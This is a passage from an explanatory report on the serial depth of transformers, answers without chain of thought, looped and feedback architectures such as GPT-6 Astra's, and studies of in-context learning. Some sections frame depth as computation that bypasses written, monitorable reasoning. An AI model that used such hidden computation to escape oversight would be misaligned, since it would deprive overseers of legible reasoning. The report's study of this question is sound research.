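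Their method treats the network as a circuit whose gates handle ordinary numbers instead of bits. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Adding up $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. A neuron with four inputs takes four steps: one to multiply the inputs by their weights, two to add the products, and one to apply the activation function. A neuron with 4,096 inputs takes 14 steps, because adding the products takes 12.

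Strictly, the depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. (Without the limit on size, a gigantic lookup table would make every network shallow.) Finding that circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the steps in circuits they could write down, which gives upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bounds are:

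| Model | Weights | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text affects depth even less. Doubling the length adds 8 steps to the smallest model and 20 to the largest.

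Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a more powerful gate than DeepMind does. It can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so a single gate can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the results and apply an activation function. They also pack two 16-bit numbers into one value where they can. By this count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's figure for the same model. Depths from the two papers are therefore not meaningfully comparable.

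For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr).$$

The logarithms come from the large sums in each layer, most of them across the width of the network and one across the text. Take a model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of 131,072 tokens. The two logarithms are 14 and 17, so the depth is

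$$100 \times (56 + 17 + 17) = 9{,}000 .$$

Doubling the width raises this to 9,400 and roughly quadruples the number of weights. Doubling the number of layers raises it to 18,000 but only doubles the number of weights. A developer can make a model much larger by widening it and leave its depth almost unchanged.

Each of the nine thousand steps is only a small piece of arithmetic, and a layer in this example uses 90 of them. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, a layer performs one step of gradient descent, so the whole pass could make about a hundred successive corrections to a guess. The Newton-like networks that Fu and colleagues trained made about three per layer, which would raise the total to perhaps three hundred. Both figures assume that the layers do nothing else.

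The count can also overstate how much a model can work out in one forward pass. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open model, is counted as deeper than similar models because each of its 61 layers performs two normalization procedures of about 100 steps each. These add up to about 12,200 steps, but each procedure handles just 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can hardly contribute to reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

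### How fast depth grows

Among open models, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. A model that uses 16 times as many weights is typically about twice as deep. They combined this with two other trends. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and under the Chinchilla scaling laws the number of weights should grow with the square root of compute. Depth would then increase by a factor of

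$$5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$$

each year and double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by their count, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

So ordinary scaling raises the limit on sequential computation only slowly. A thousandfold increase in the weights used per token would make a model about six times as deep. But Merrill and Sabharwal showed that depth growing only with the logarithm of the input length is enough to solve some problems that probably can't be solved with any fixed number of layers. A little more depth would therefore help a lot with a learning method that can be parallelized in a similar way, but not with one that needs a separate step for every example.

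### Answers without written reasoning

A model's depth is part of its design and doesn't tell us what the model can do with that depth once trained. To find out, researchers ask for the answer immediately and don't let the model write any reasoning.

Researchers often express how much a model can work out in one forward pass as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI testing organization METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* applied this measure to math problems that models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT). Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. The horizon had been doubling every nine months, although that trend is based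 only on Anthropic's frontier models.

Gould, Ward and colleagues extended the idea to a wide range of tasks in *Think Fast* (2026). They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes without written reasoning, with an uncertainty range from 50 seconds to about an hour. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

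GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to have already passed the forecast for 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it on most of the same tasks and estimated its horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The post also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute got an estimate of 30 minutes using mathematics alone.

These figures are uncertain because the tasks had become too easy. Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so a curve fitted to the real data gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. To get a usable estimate, the researchers invented ten benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. With three such benchmarks instead of ten, the central estimate rises from about 20 minutes to about 40, and the top of the range to nearly five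 hours. A reader of the post reasonably objected that Astra might well solve some tasks of more than two hours, and that the data support little more than "somewhere north of 8 minutes". Astra's success rate also falls so gradually as tasks get longer that a single horizon describes it poorly. At 80% reliability, the estimate is only a minute or two.

The scores on individual tasks are more informative. In each of the tests below, the model had to give its answer as a single token.

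| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. This fits Chen, Peng and Wu's result that extra layers make longer chains of lookups easy, since a model with dozens of layers should have more than enough for ten. Astra did much worse on Sudoku and KenKen, which usually require making one deduction after another and going back when one fails. Too few sequential steps would explain this weakness, but so would poor training on such puzzles.

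The ARC-AGI scores are the most direct evidence about learning from context. Each puzzle illustrates an unfamiliar rule with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. On the harder set, GPT-5.5 almost never gave the right answer in one pass, while Astra did more than half the time. The task was easier than drawing the complete grid because the answers were single tokens, and Astra may have trained on many similar puzzles. Still, the scores show a large change in how much a model can infer from examples without writing anything down.

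### How ability can grow faster than depth

If the horizon in mathematics kept doubling every nine months and model depth kept doubling every three and a half years, the horizon would grow about 25-fold each time depth doubled. The two trends come from different groups of models, but the gap between them is wide enough to need explaining.

Part of the explanation is that models can do more work in parallel. The researchers who tested Astra added filler tokens to its prompts (the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on), with a sentence of explanation, and checked that it produced no hidden reasoning. On competition mathematics, accuracy rose from a baseline of 77% by 6.5 points with 50 filler tokens and by 12.4 points with 500, but 1,000 tokens did no better than 500.

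Filler tokens, like the padding in Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs, add room for parallel work but no depth. That extra room is probably why they helped Astra, but the benefit depended heavily on the task. On a set of difficult science questions the gain was at most about 4 points, and on a numerical test of strategic reasoning ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points.

Redwood Research found that repeating the problem in the prompt also improves mathematical performance substantially. Repetition adds positions too, but it may help for another reason. A decoder processes the first sentence of a problem without access to the question at the end. When the sentence appears again, the question is already in context, so the model can use it to process the sentence.

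Wider networks can do more work in parallel at each position, but the formula shows that this adds little to depth. When learning from a prompt, a model could use the extra width to test many candidate rules against the examples at once instead of repeatedly revising one rule. Nobody has shown that Astra does this.

Stored knowledge can also replace steps of computation. A person who knows the standard trick for a competition problem doesn't have to derive it, and a model that stores more results and methods has less left to compute. Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the weights, can store more with little extra computation per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automatic calculator to examine one such model with 91 billion weights, of which each token uses 11 billion. The calculator gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, though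 on a much shorter text. A mixture-of-experts model can also be deeper than an ordinary one. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applies the calculator to Gemma 4 and reports a depth of 21,235 for the 26-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the ordinary 31-billion-weight model.

Training can also teach a model to use its existing layers better. Fu and colleagues' regression networks did more with each layer than the best hand-built construction. For language models, Sheffield and colleagues describe a method by Deng and others that trains a model to do several steps of a written chain of thought in one forward pass, without adding layers. A model that has learned to reason in text could get better this way at reasoning without writing out the steps, at least until the steps need more layers than it has.

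Depth may matter more than its slow growth suggests. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from the *Think Fast* experiments on open models that a model with 1.3 times as many layers has twice the time horizon. At that rate, growth of 22% a year in depth would double the horizon about every 16 months, which is more than half of the growth Redwood Research measured. But the post warns that the experiments had several confounders. Deeper models are usually also larger and better trained, so some of the effect attributed to depth probably comes from size and data.

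### Looped models and the depth of Astra

Running a transformer's layers in a loop before it writes each token adds depth without adding weights. Running the whole network $k$ times multiplies its depth by $k$. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* describes a looped language model, built by Geiping and colleagues in 2025, that was trained mostly with 32 loops or fewer and could make use of 64 when answering.

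Loops suit learning methods that repeat one correction many times, as von Oswald and colleagues' single trained layer did on a tiny scale. But each pass through the loop uses the same weights, whereas separate layers can do different things. Looping a 32-layer model twice therefore gives it the depth of a 64-layer model but a narrower range of computations.

In an ordinary looped model, the number of loops per token still limits depth. Geiping and colleagues also proposed a version in which the loops share their stored keys and values. An early loop at one position can then read what a late loop computed at a previous position and process it further. Sheffield and colleagues point out that depth in this version grows in proportion to the length of the text.

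OpenAI may have used looping in a leading commercial model, Astra. In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that part of Astra's network uses the technique. Kahn (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote publicly that "the depth of the computation graph" of OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth, and Pachocki didn't say how OpenAI counts depth or mention loops. The guess in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* that Astra runs three or four loops is speculation.

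Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that a looped model can still write a chain of thought, though it may need to write a shorter one. Reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, just as adding ordinary layers does. This corrects another impression given by Kahn's article, that a looped model produces no readable text except its final answer.

Pachocki's statement is compatible with a large increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. If 1.3 times the layers doubled the horizon, doubling or tripling the depth would multiply it by 6 to 18. That would raise GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to between 19 and 55 minutes, close to the range that researchers estimated for Astra. Extra depth could therefore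 explain most of Astra's improvement. But the agreement may be luck, because every number in the calculation is rough and looping probably helps less than adding new layers.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops. Making an ordinary transformer deeper means training a new, slower model, but adding loops to a looped transformer might take only a change of setting or a little extra training. Nobody knows whether hundreds of loops would help a large model.

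### Carrying thoughts from one token to the next

More radical designs feed a model's internal state back into the bottom of the network without first converting it to words. In an ordinary transformer, later positions can use a result computed in layer 40 only in the layers above it. The result can reach layer 1 only if the model writes it out as tokens, and a token holds much less information than the internal state. Gemma 3 1B has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token carries at most 18 bits. Its internal state at each position consists of 1,152 16-bit numbers, or 18,432 bits, 1,024 times as much.

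COCONUT, a method Meta researchers published in 2024, feeds the model's final internal state back in as the next input during reasoning, instead of a token. Each repetition adds a whole forward pass to the opaque depth, so a thousand repetitions in the 100-layer example would come to 9 million steps of arithmetic.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written token and send the internal state along with it. If $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents the latest token and $h_{t-1}$ is the state at the top of the network that produced it, the next input is

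$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t).$$

Training sets the matrices $W^H$ and $W^G$. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the token determines how much of each part of the state gets through. The extra computation is less than 1% of a forward pass.

Training such a model is harder because each input also depends on the state at the previous position. A transformer normally trains on every position of a text at once, since the text already supplies all the tokens, but with feedback it would have to train one token at a time. Wang and colleagues avoided this by running the network over the whole text two or three times, with each later run taking in the states from the run before, shifted by one position. They used ordinary training for about three quarters of the time and added the repeated runs late.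 When they used at most two runs, the feedback became unstable once it continued for longer than in training. Using three runs for only 3% of the batches fixed this, and the feedback stayed stable even over 1,000 rounds.

Their models had a billion weights and trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They matched or nearly matched standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and they often needed shorter written reasoning. The gain is useful but modest for a design that removes a basic restriction, and nobody has published a test at the scale of the leading models.

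Wang and colleagues say that feedback adds no depth to generation in the long run, while Sheffield and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' model as a prime example of greatly increased depth. Both are right. An ordinary transformer that writes 1,000 tokens already performs 1,000 forward passes in sequence. Feedback doesn't change that total, but it means the sequential computation no longer has to pass through the written tokens. For example, a model estimating 20 regression coefficients could keep all 20 in its internal state and improve them at each token without writing any of them out.

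For a forward pass of 9,000 steps, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | Longest computation that bypasses written text |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer, any amount of written reasoning | 9,000 steps |
| Whole network looped four times per token | 36,000 steps |
| COCONUT-style reasoning for 1,000 steps | 9 million steps |
| Full-bandwidth transformer writing 1,000 tokens | 9 million steps |

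Some designs that carry information from token to token gain less than this. Mamba, an alternative to attention, updates an internal state one token at a time, but the updates are simple enough in form for a circuit to combine them in pairs, like the shuffles of five objects. The circuit's depth therefore grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

A model whose design allows a very long computation may not learn to use it. DiffusionGemma, a Google model from 2026, drafts a block of text at once and then revises it in up to 48 rounds, passing internal vectors from each round to the next. Engels and colleagues calculated that its depth is at most 608,016, about 29 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. When they restricted the vectors to the information in a few likely tokens at each position, performance on their benchmarks did not suffer. Most of those tokens were guesses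 at the final wording at that position or nearby ones. If the tokens are counted as readable, the depth falls to 23,571, about 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. They also found early signs of more unusual behaviour, such as reasoning out of order, but the model seemed to use most of its extra depth for working out what to write.

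## How learning from context changes as language models grow

A model with more layers could run a better learning algorithm, but it may not have acquired one. To find out, researchers give models of different sizes something new to learn and measure how much each one improves.

### What a fair comparison needs

Larger models know more, so they usually score higher whether or not they learn anything from the prompt. A fair test therefore needs a task that was absent from the training text. Every model should receive the same examples, since the choice of examples can change the result. The test also needs a baseline that separates learning a task from recognizing it, such as the same prompt with random labels. The difference

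$$\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{accuracy with random labels}$$

shows how much a model gained from knowing which label goes with which input. Ideally, the models would differ only in size. Google's PaLM models come close, because the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights had the same training data and procedure.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested models on a task that none could have seen in training. They took private messages that two of them had sent each other and asked models to identify who wrote each one. A model might already know what identifying an author involves, but it could learn these two people's styles only from the prompt. The Llama 2 models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, all did better than chance, and the larger ones were more accurate. This is good evidence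 that learning from context improves with size, at least on a task that needs only a rough impression of each writer.

### Random labels

Brown and colleagues found in 2020 that GPT-3's accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples in its prompt. In 2022, Min and colleagues cast doubt on whether this was evidence of learning. In their experiment, which the Stanford AI Lab's post describes, giving the examples random labels barely reduced accuracy.

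Kossen and colleagues repeated the experiment with more sensitive measurements. A transformer predicts every token from the tokens before it, so one forward pass over a long list of labelled examples shows how well the model predicts the second label, the tenth and the hundredth. The researchers also recorded the probability the model gave the right label, which can fall a long way before the model's first choice changes. Random labels nearly always made predictions worse on tasks the model could do in the first place, and always did for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2.

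Min and colleagues had used 16 examples per prompt, and random labels do more damage as the number of examples grows. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion weights, and random labels affect larger models more. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern across three families of models. As models grew, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat, while accuracy with arbitrary symbols as labels rose. The rise was steeper for judging sentiment than for the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

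How well a model learns from context doesn't depend only on its size. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during pre-training, and that models with stronger competition were worse at learning from context. When they combined the two abilities adaptively, two small models outperformed one with more than twice as many weights. A small model may therefore have a better learning algorithm than its ordinary answers suggest.

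### Flipped labels

Reversing every label is a harder test. If every good review in a prompt is labeled "negative", a model has to act against what it learned in training to follow the examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels on six tasks with two possible answers, using 16 examples of each answer. They scored the models against the original labels, so a model that ignored the examples would keep its usual accuracy, while one that followed them would fall well below 50%.

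When the labels in the prompt's examples were flipped, small models hardly changed their answers, while the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% and accuracy in the PaLM series fell as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale. But GPT-3, even with 175 billion weights, fell only to the level of guessing. OpenAI never disclosed the size of text-davinci-002, which had also had post-training. The PaLM results are better evidence about size, but post-training changed those too. After instruction tuning, no PaLM model fell below guessing, though the tuned models were better at learning meaningless labels such as "Foo" and "Bar". The 8-billion-weight version gained 9.6 points on that task, almost catching up with the untuned 62-billion-weight model.

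Later experiments don't support a sharp threshold. Kossen and colleagues found that smaller models also shift their predictions when the labels are flipped. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text.

Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights and reached the opposite conclusion in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*. With eight flipped examples, an 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 47.4% on film reviews, compared with 92.5% when the labels were correct. This score is about halfway between ignoring the examples and following them. On sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered scores by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered them by more than 40. The model's answers were still shifting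 toward the flipped labels at eight examples, so this experiment does not show that it would never have adopted them.

Kossen and colleagues used as many examples as would fit in the prompt and found that learning levelled off. Their models often gave the flipped label, but less confidently than they gave the normal one. The table shows how much more uncertain the Llama 2 models were with flipped labels. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is zero for a completely confident prediction.

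| Task | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Topics of news articles | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

As models grew, the gap between normal and flipped labels shrank on film reviews, stayed about the same on financial news and widened on news topics. Larger models may be more confident with the normal labels, which would widen the gap even if they learned the flipped ones as well as smaller models do. These figures don't show whether scaling can remove the problem.

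An ideal learner would not level off if it knew that one fixed rule governed all the labels. Suppose it starts by believing that the normal rule is a million times as likely as the flipped one, and that each flipped example is nine times as likely under the flipped rule as under the normal one. Seven examples multiply the odds by $9^7$, or about 4.8 million, which is enough to reverse the belief. After ten examples, the flipped rule is about 3,500 times as likely as the normal one. A learner could reasonably remain less certain if it allowed for mislabeled examples or a rule that might change back, both of which are common in real text.

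The level at which learning stopped may also have depended on prompt length. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tested flipped labels on financial news, a setting taken from Agarwal and colleagues' work on many-shot learning, which puts hundreds of examples or more in a prompt. The language model came to use the flipped labels, but it needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona.

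### Learning a language from a book

Once prompts could hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, researchers could test how models learn from far more examples. Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that accuracy kept improving as they added many more examples, on language and other tasks, although their main results came from one model.

The best-known test of this kind uses Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. Tanzer and colleagues gave models a Kalamang grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then asked them to translate new ones. Google's Gemini team later reported that Gemini 1.5, with all this material in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. That would be impressive if the model had worked out the language from the grammar book's explanations.

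In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) found that Gemini mostly hadn't learned to translate from the book's explanations. They separated the explanations from the example sentences and tested the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on 100 sentences. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the letters and words of a translation match a reference translation.

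| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| A small selection of example sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| All the book's examples and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

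The book's explanations helped when the model had nothing else, but added almost nothing when it also had the example sentences. Eight hundred tokens of example sentences were more useful for translating into Kalamang than the whole book. A translation model with 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned on the book's sentences, came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book in its prompt. So on this task, a small specialized model learned about as much from ordinary gradient descent as a much more general model learned from its context.

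Aycock and colleagues also criticized the earlier evaluations. The original test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences each, and in the Gemini evaluation, the person whose translations served as the human standard also rated both their own translations and the model's. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), which repeated the one-book test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, notes that even native speakers disagreed about which translation was most natural.

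*Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) also found little benefit from grammar when translating Manchu, even after selecting the passages of a grammar book that applied to each sentence. But Aycock and colleagues found that adding a standardized list of grammatical features to the example sentences helped Gemini tell correct Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. The model could therefore use some grammatical information when it came in a suitable form and the task depended on it.

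None of these studies compares models that differ only in size. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights benefited much less from the book's examples than Gemini did, scoring 9.7 when translating into Kalamang, but the two models differ in many ways besides size.

Post-training can improve this kind of learning without making the model larger. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model to translate other rare languages using dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, grammar passages in its prompt. The model wrote out its reasoning and was rewarded only for how closely its final translation matched the reference. Its score for translating into Kalamang, which was not in this training, rose from 0.256 to 0.346 on a similar measure that runs from 0 to 1. Its average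 over five unseen languages rose from 0.18 to 0.27.

Training the same model to imitate reference translations worked better than reinforcement learning on the languages used in training, but it lowered the model's average score on unseen languages to 0.09. Reinforcement learning apparently taught the model to use the material in its prompt better, although some of the gain may have come from formatting its answers more reliably. If a modest amount of post-training can change learning from context this much, we can learn little about pre-training by comparing finished commercial models.

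### Efficiency as examples accumulate

A model can keep improving with more examples and still waste much of the information in them. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (Joo and Klabjan, 2025) measured this waste in small transformers, using a task for which the best possible predictions can be calculated. Each prompt contained noisy points from a hidden curve made of waves with up to ten frequencies. The model had to infer how many frequencies the curve used and how strong each wave was. The Bayes-optimal method fits a curve for every possible number of frequencies, then averages the fits, weighted by their probability given the data.

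Joo and Klabjan then compared how many examples the transformer and the optimal method needed to reach a given accuracy. The transformer needed at most 10% more for easy targets, which took about 19 examples or fewer, and about 45% more for the hardest targets it ever reached. They also compared it with standard statistical methods that choose a single number of frequencies. The transformer beat these when examples were scarce, but on the hardest targets it failed to match them in about 20% of cases, even with three times as many examples.

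They explain this by splitting the transformer's avoidable error into two parts. One is the error that even the optimal method makes because it hasn't had enough examples, and it shrinks as examples accumulate. The other is the transformer's excess error, which soon stops shrinking. Suppose the optimal method's error after $t$ examples is $1/\sqrt{t}$ and the transformer's is always 0.01 higher. To reach a target error $q$, they need

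$$\frac{1}{q^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{(q - 0.01)^2}$$

examples respectively.

| Target error | Optimal method | Transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25 | 28 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 625 | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | Never reaches it | |

A small, constant flaw is therefore hard to notice in short prompts but decisive in long ones. Joo and Klabjan prove a general version of this and call the inefficiency intrinsic to learning from context. But their proof relies on an assumption, drawn from their experiments, that the excess error never falls below some fixed amount.

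Joo and Klabjan varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the width of transformers from half to three times the standard values, and found that larger networks had less excess error. Training on longer prompts also reduced it. However, the excess error never approached zero as examples accumulated, so each network had some level of accuracy it could not reach. These experiments give no sign of a limit that scaling could not remove, but based on the usual scaling laws, Joo and Klabjan expect that reducing the excess error much further would take enormous increases in data or computing power.

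The experiment also used networks far smaller than language models, trained on prompts of 50 examples and tested on prompts of up to 100. The excess error rose sharply beyond 50 examples, which is as much a failure to handle unfamiliar lengths as a failure to learn.

### Departures from Bayesian behaviour

Language models also break rules that any consistent Bayesian learner would follow. The coin formula illustrates one of them. After three heads in four flips, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. One more flip will change this to 5/7 if it lands heads and 4/7 if it lands tails. Averaged over what the learner expects to happen,

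$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

so the learner does not expect its estimate to move in either direction. If it did, it should have changed the estimate already. Krishna Kumar cites work by Falck and colleagues from 2024 as evidence that learning from context violates Bayesian consistency.

The order of the coin flips doesn't change the formula's result either, but the order of examples does change a language model's predictions. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of normal and flipped examples in three arrangements: normal first, flipped first, and alternating. A learner that weighed all the examples equally would make the same predictions after seeing any of the three. In almost every combination of task and model, the predictions differed, and they leaned towards the rule that the most recent examples followed.

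The models favour recent examples, which shows that they are not Bayesian learners for a single fixed rule. They may still be good learners for text, because writers change the subject and recent sentences are usually a better guide to the next one than sentences from ten pages back. A Bayesian learner that expected the rule to change would also favour recent examples. Pre-training rewards expectations that suit text, so models of any size could favour recent examples without this limiting how sophisticated their learning algorithms can be.

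### Unfamiliar formal tasks

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two open models on nine artificial tasks, with 1.89 million predictions per model. One task was to decide whether a string contained a certain pattern, and another was to check whether a list of moves led through a maze. Each prompt contained up to 100 examples. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that learned the rule could score at most 95% by applying it.

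Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples and peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than earlier studies usually gave. The table shows the best average score the language models reached with any type of prompt, next to the score of the best of three conventional methods: decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
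| Finding a fixed pattern | 94% | 87% |
| Checking a vending machine's balance | 81% | 84% |
| Parity | 80% | 95% |
| Checking the result of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Checking whether a string is another reversed | 61% | 72% |

The comparison favours the conventional methods, which had a training set of 2,000 examples. The language models also did worse when the test problems came from a different distribution than the examples, for instance with larger mazes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often gave the best scores but made the models most sensitive to this change. De Wynter concludes that learning from context is real learning but is not robust.

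Scores also differed by up to 31 points between tasks that de Wynter considers closely related, from 94% for finding a pattern to 63% for following a path through a maze. A finite automaton can solve both. A transformer can check every position for a short pattern at once, but must keep track of where each move leads to follow a path. The gap may therefore reflect the models' limited serial depth more than a failure to learn the rule.

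We can't tell from this study whether these weaknesses shrink with size. GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy with most types of prompt but was also the most sensitive to changes in the test problems. The four models' scores grew closer as the models were given more examples. De Wynter takes this as a sign that the outcome depends less on the model than on the way all such models generate text, but the models may also have been approaching the same ceiling on the easy tasks. De Wynter didn't test models trained to reason at length, but expects that they would do better and still have some of the same weaknesses.

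### Unfamiliar environments

The ARC Prize Foundation released the newest test of this ability, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It puts a system into small interactive environments, all of which people can solve, without giving examples or explaining the rules or the goal. The system has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as success, and use what it has learned as the levels get harder.

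*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, reports that the best score among leading models when the benchmark was released was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the foundation's later results, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations and actions between the model and the environment, and the foundation treats it as the score to compare with other models. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing a long context.

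The model's weights don't change while it explores an environment, so anything it learns there must be in its context, which includes any notes it writes. These scores are therefore strong evidence against the claim that models with fixed weights learn only by recognizing tasks they already know, unless recognizing a task includes combining familiar ideas to work out how an unfamiliar environment works. They are also a reason not to treat models' failures in 2023 or 2024 as limits.

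But the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% can't be credited to pre-training alone, because reinforcement learning can directly reward trying things out, noticing mistakes and revising a plan. Developers also had months after the release to train on similar environments, though those used for official scores were not public. The models come from different companies that don't disclose model sizes, and Astra reportedly has a different architecture. The rise from 62.7% to 99.9% involved no change of model, so a low score can reflect how the software handles a model's context as well as how well the model learns.

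## Whether a model with fixed weights can keep learning from its context

A model that learns the rules of a small game from its context has nothing left to learn once it has solved the game. People can keep learning for decades, using what they learned one year to understand something harder the next. Researchers disagree about whether a language model could do this while its weights stay fixed.

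Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a model with fixed weights cannot keep learning from its context. His standard examples of learning are AlphaZero, which started from random play and improved over millions of games, and a teenager who becomes a world expert over 20 years. AlphaZero learns by permanently changing its weights, and the teenager learns by permanently changing connections in the brain. Byrnes writes that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip those 20 years, and that no prompt could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

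His argument, with the parts he added in the discussion below the post, has five premises:

1. Open-ended learning takes a huge number of weight changes, each building on earlier ones.
2. A trained language model has fixed weights, so it would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing text.
3. The concepts of a new field build on one another, so a learner has to understand them in order. Nobody can understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication.
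4. Every forward pass reads the context afresh and has only a limited number of layers in which to understand it.
5. Notes that the model writes for itself are just more text, which every later forward pass also has to understand from scratch.

If all five are true, a model cannot master a deep enough set of new concepts from its context, however long the context is.

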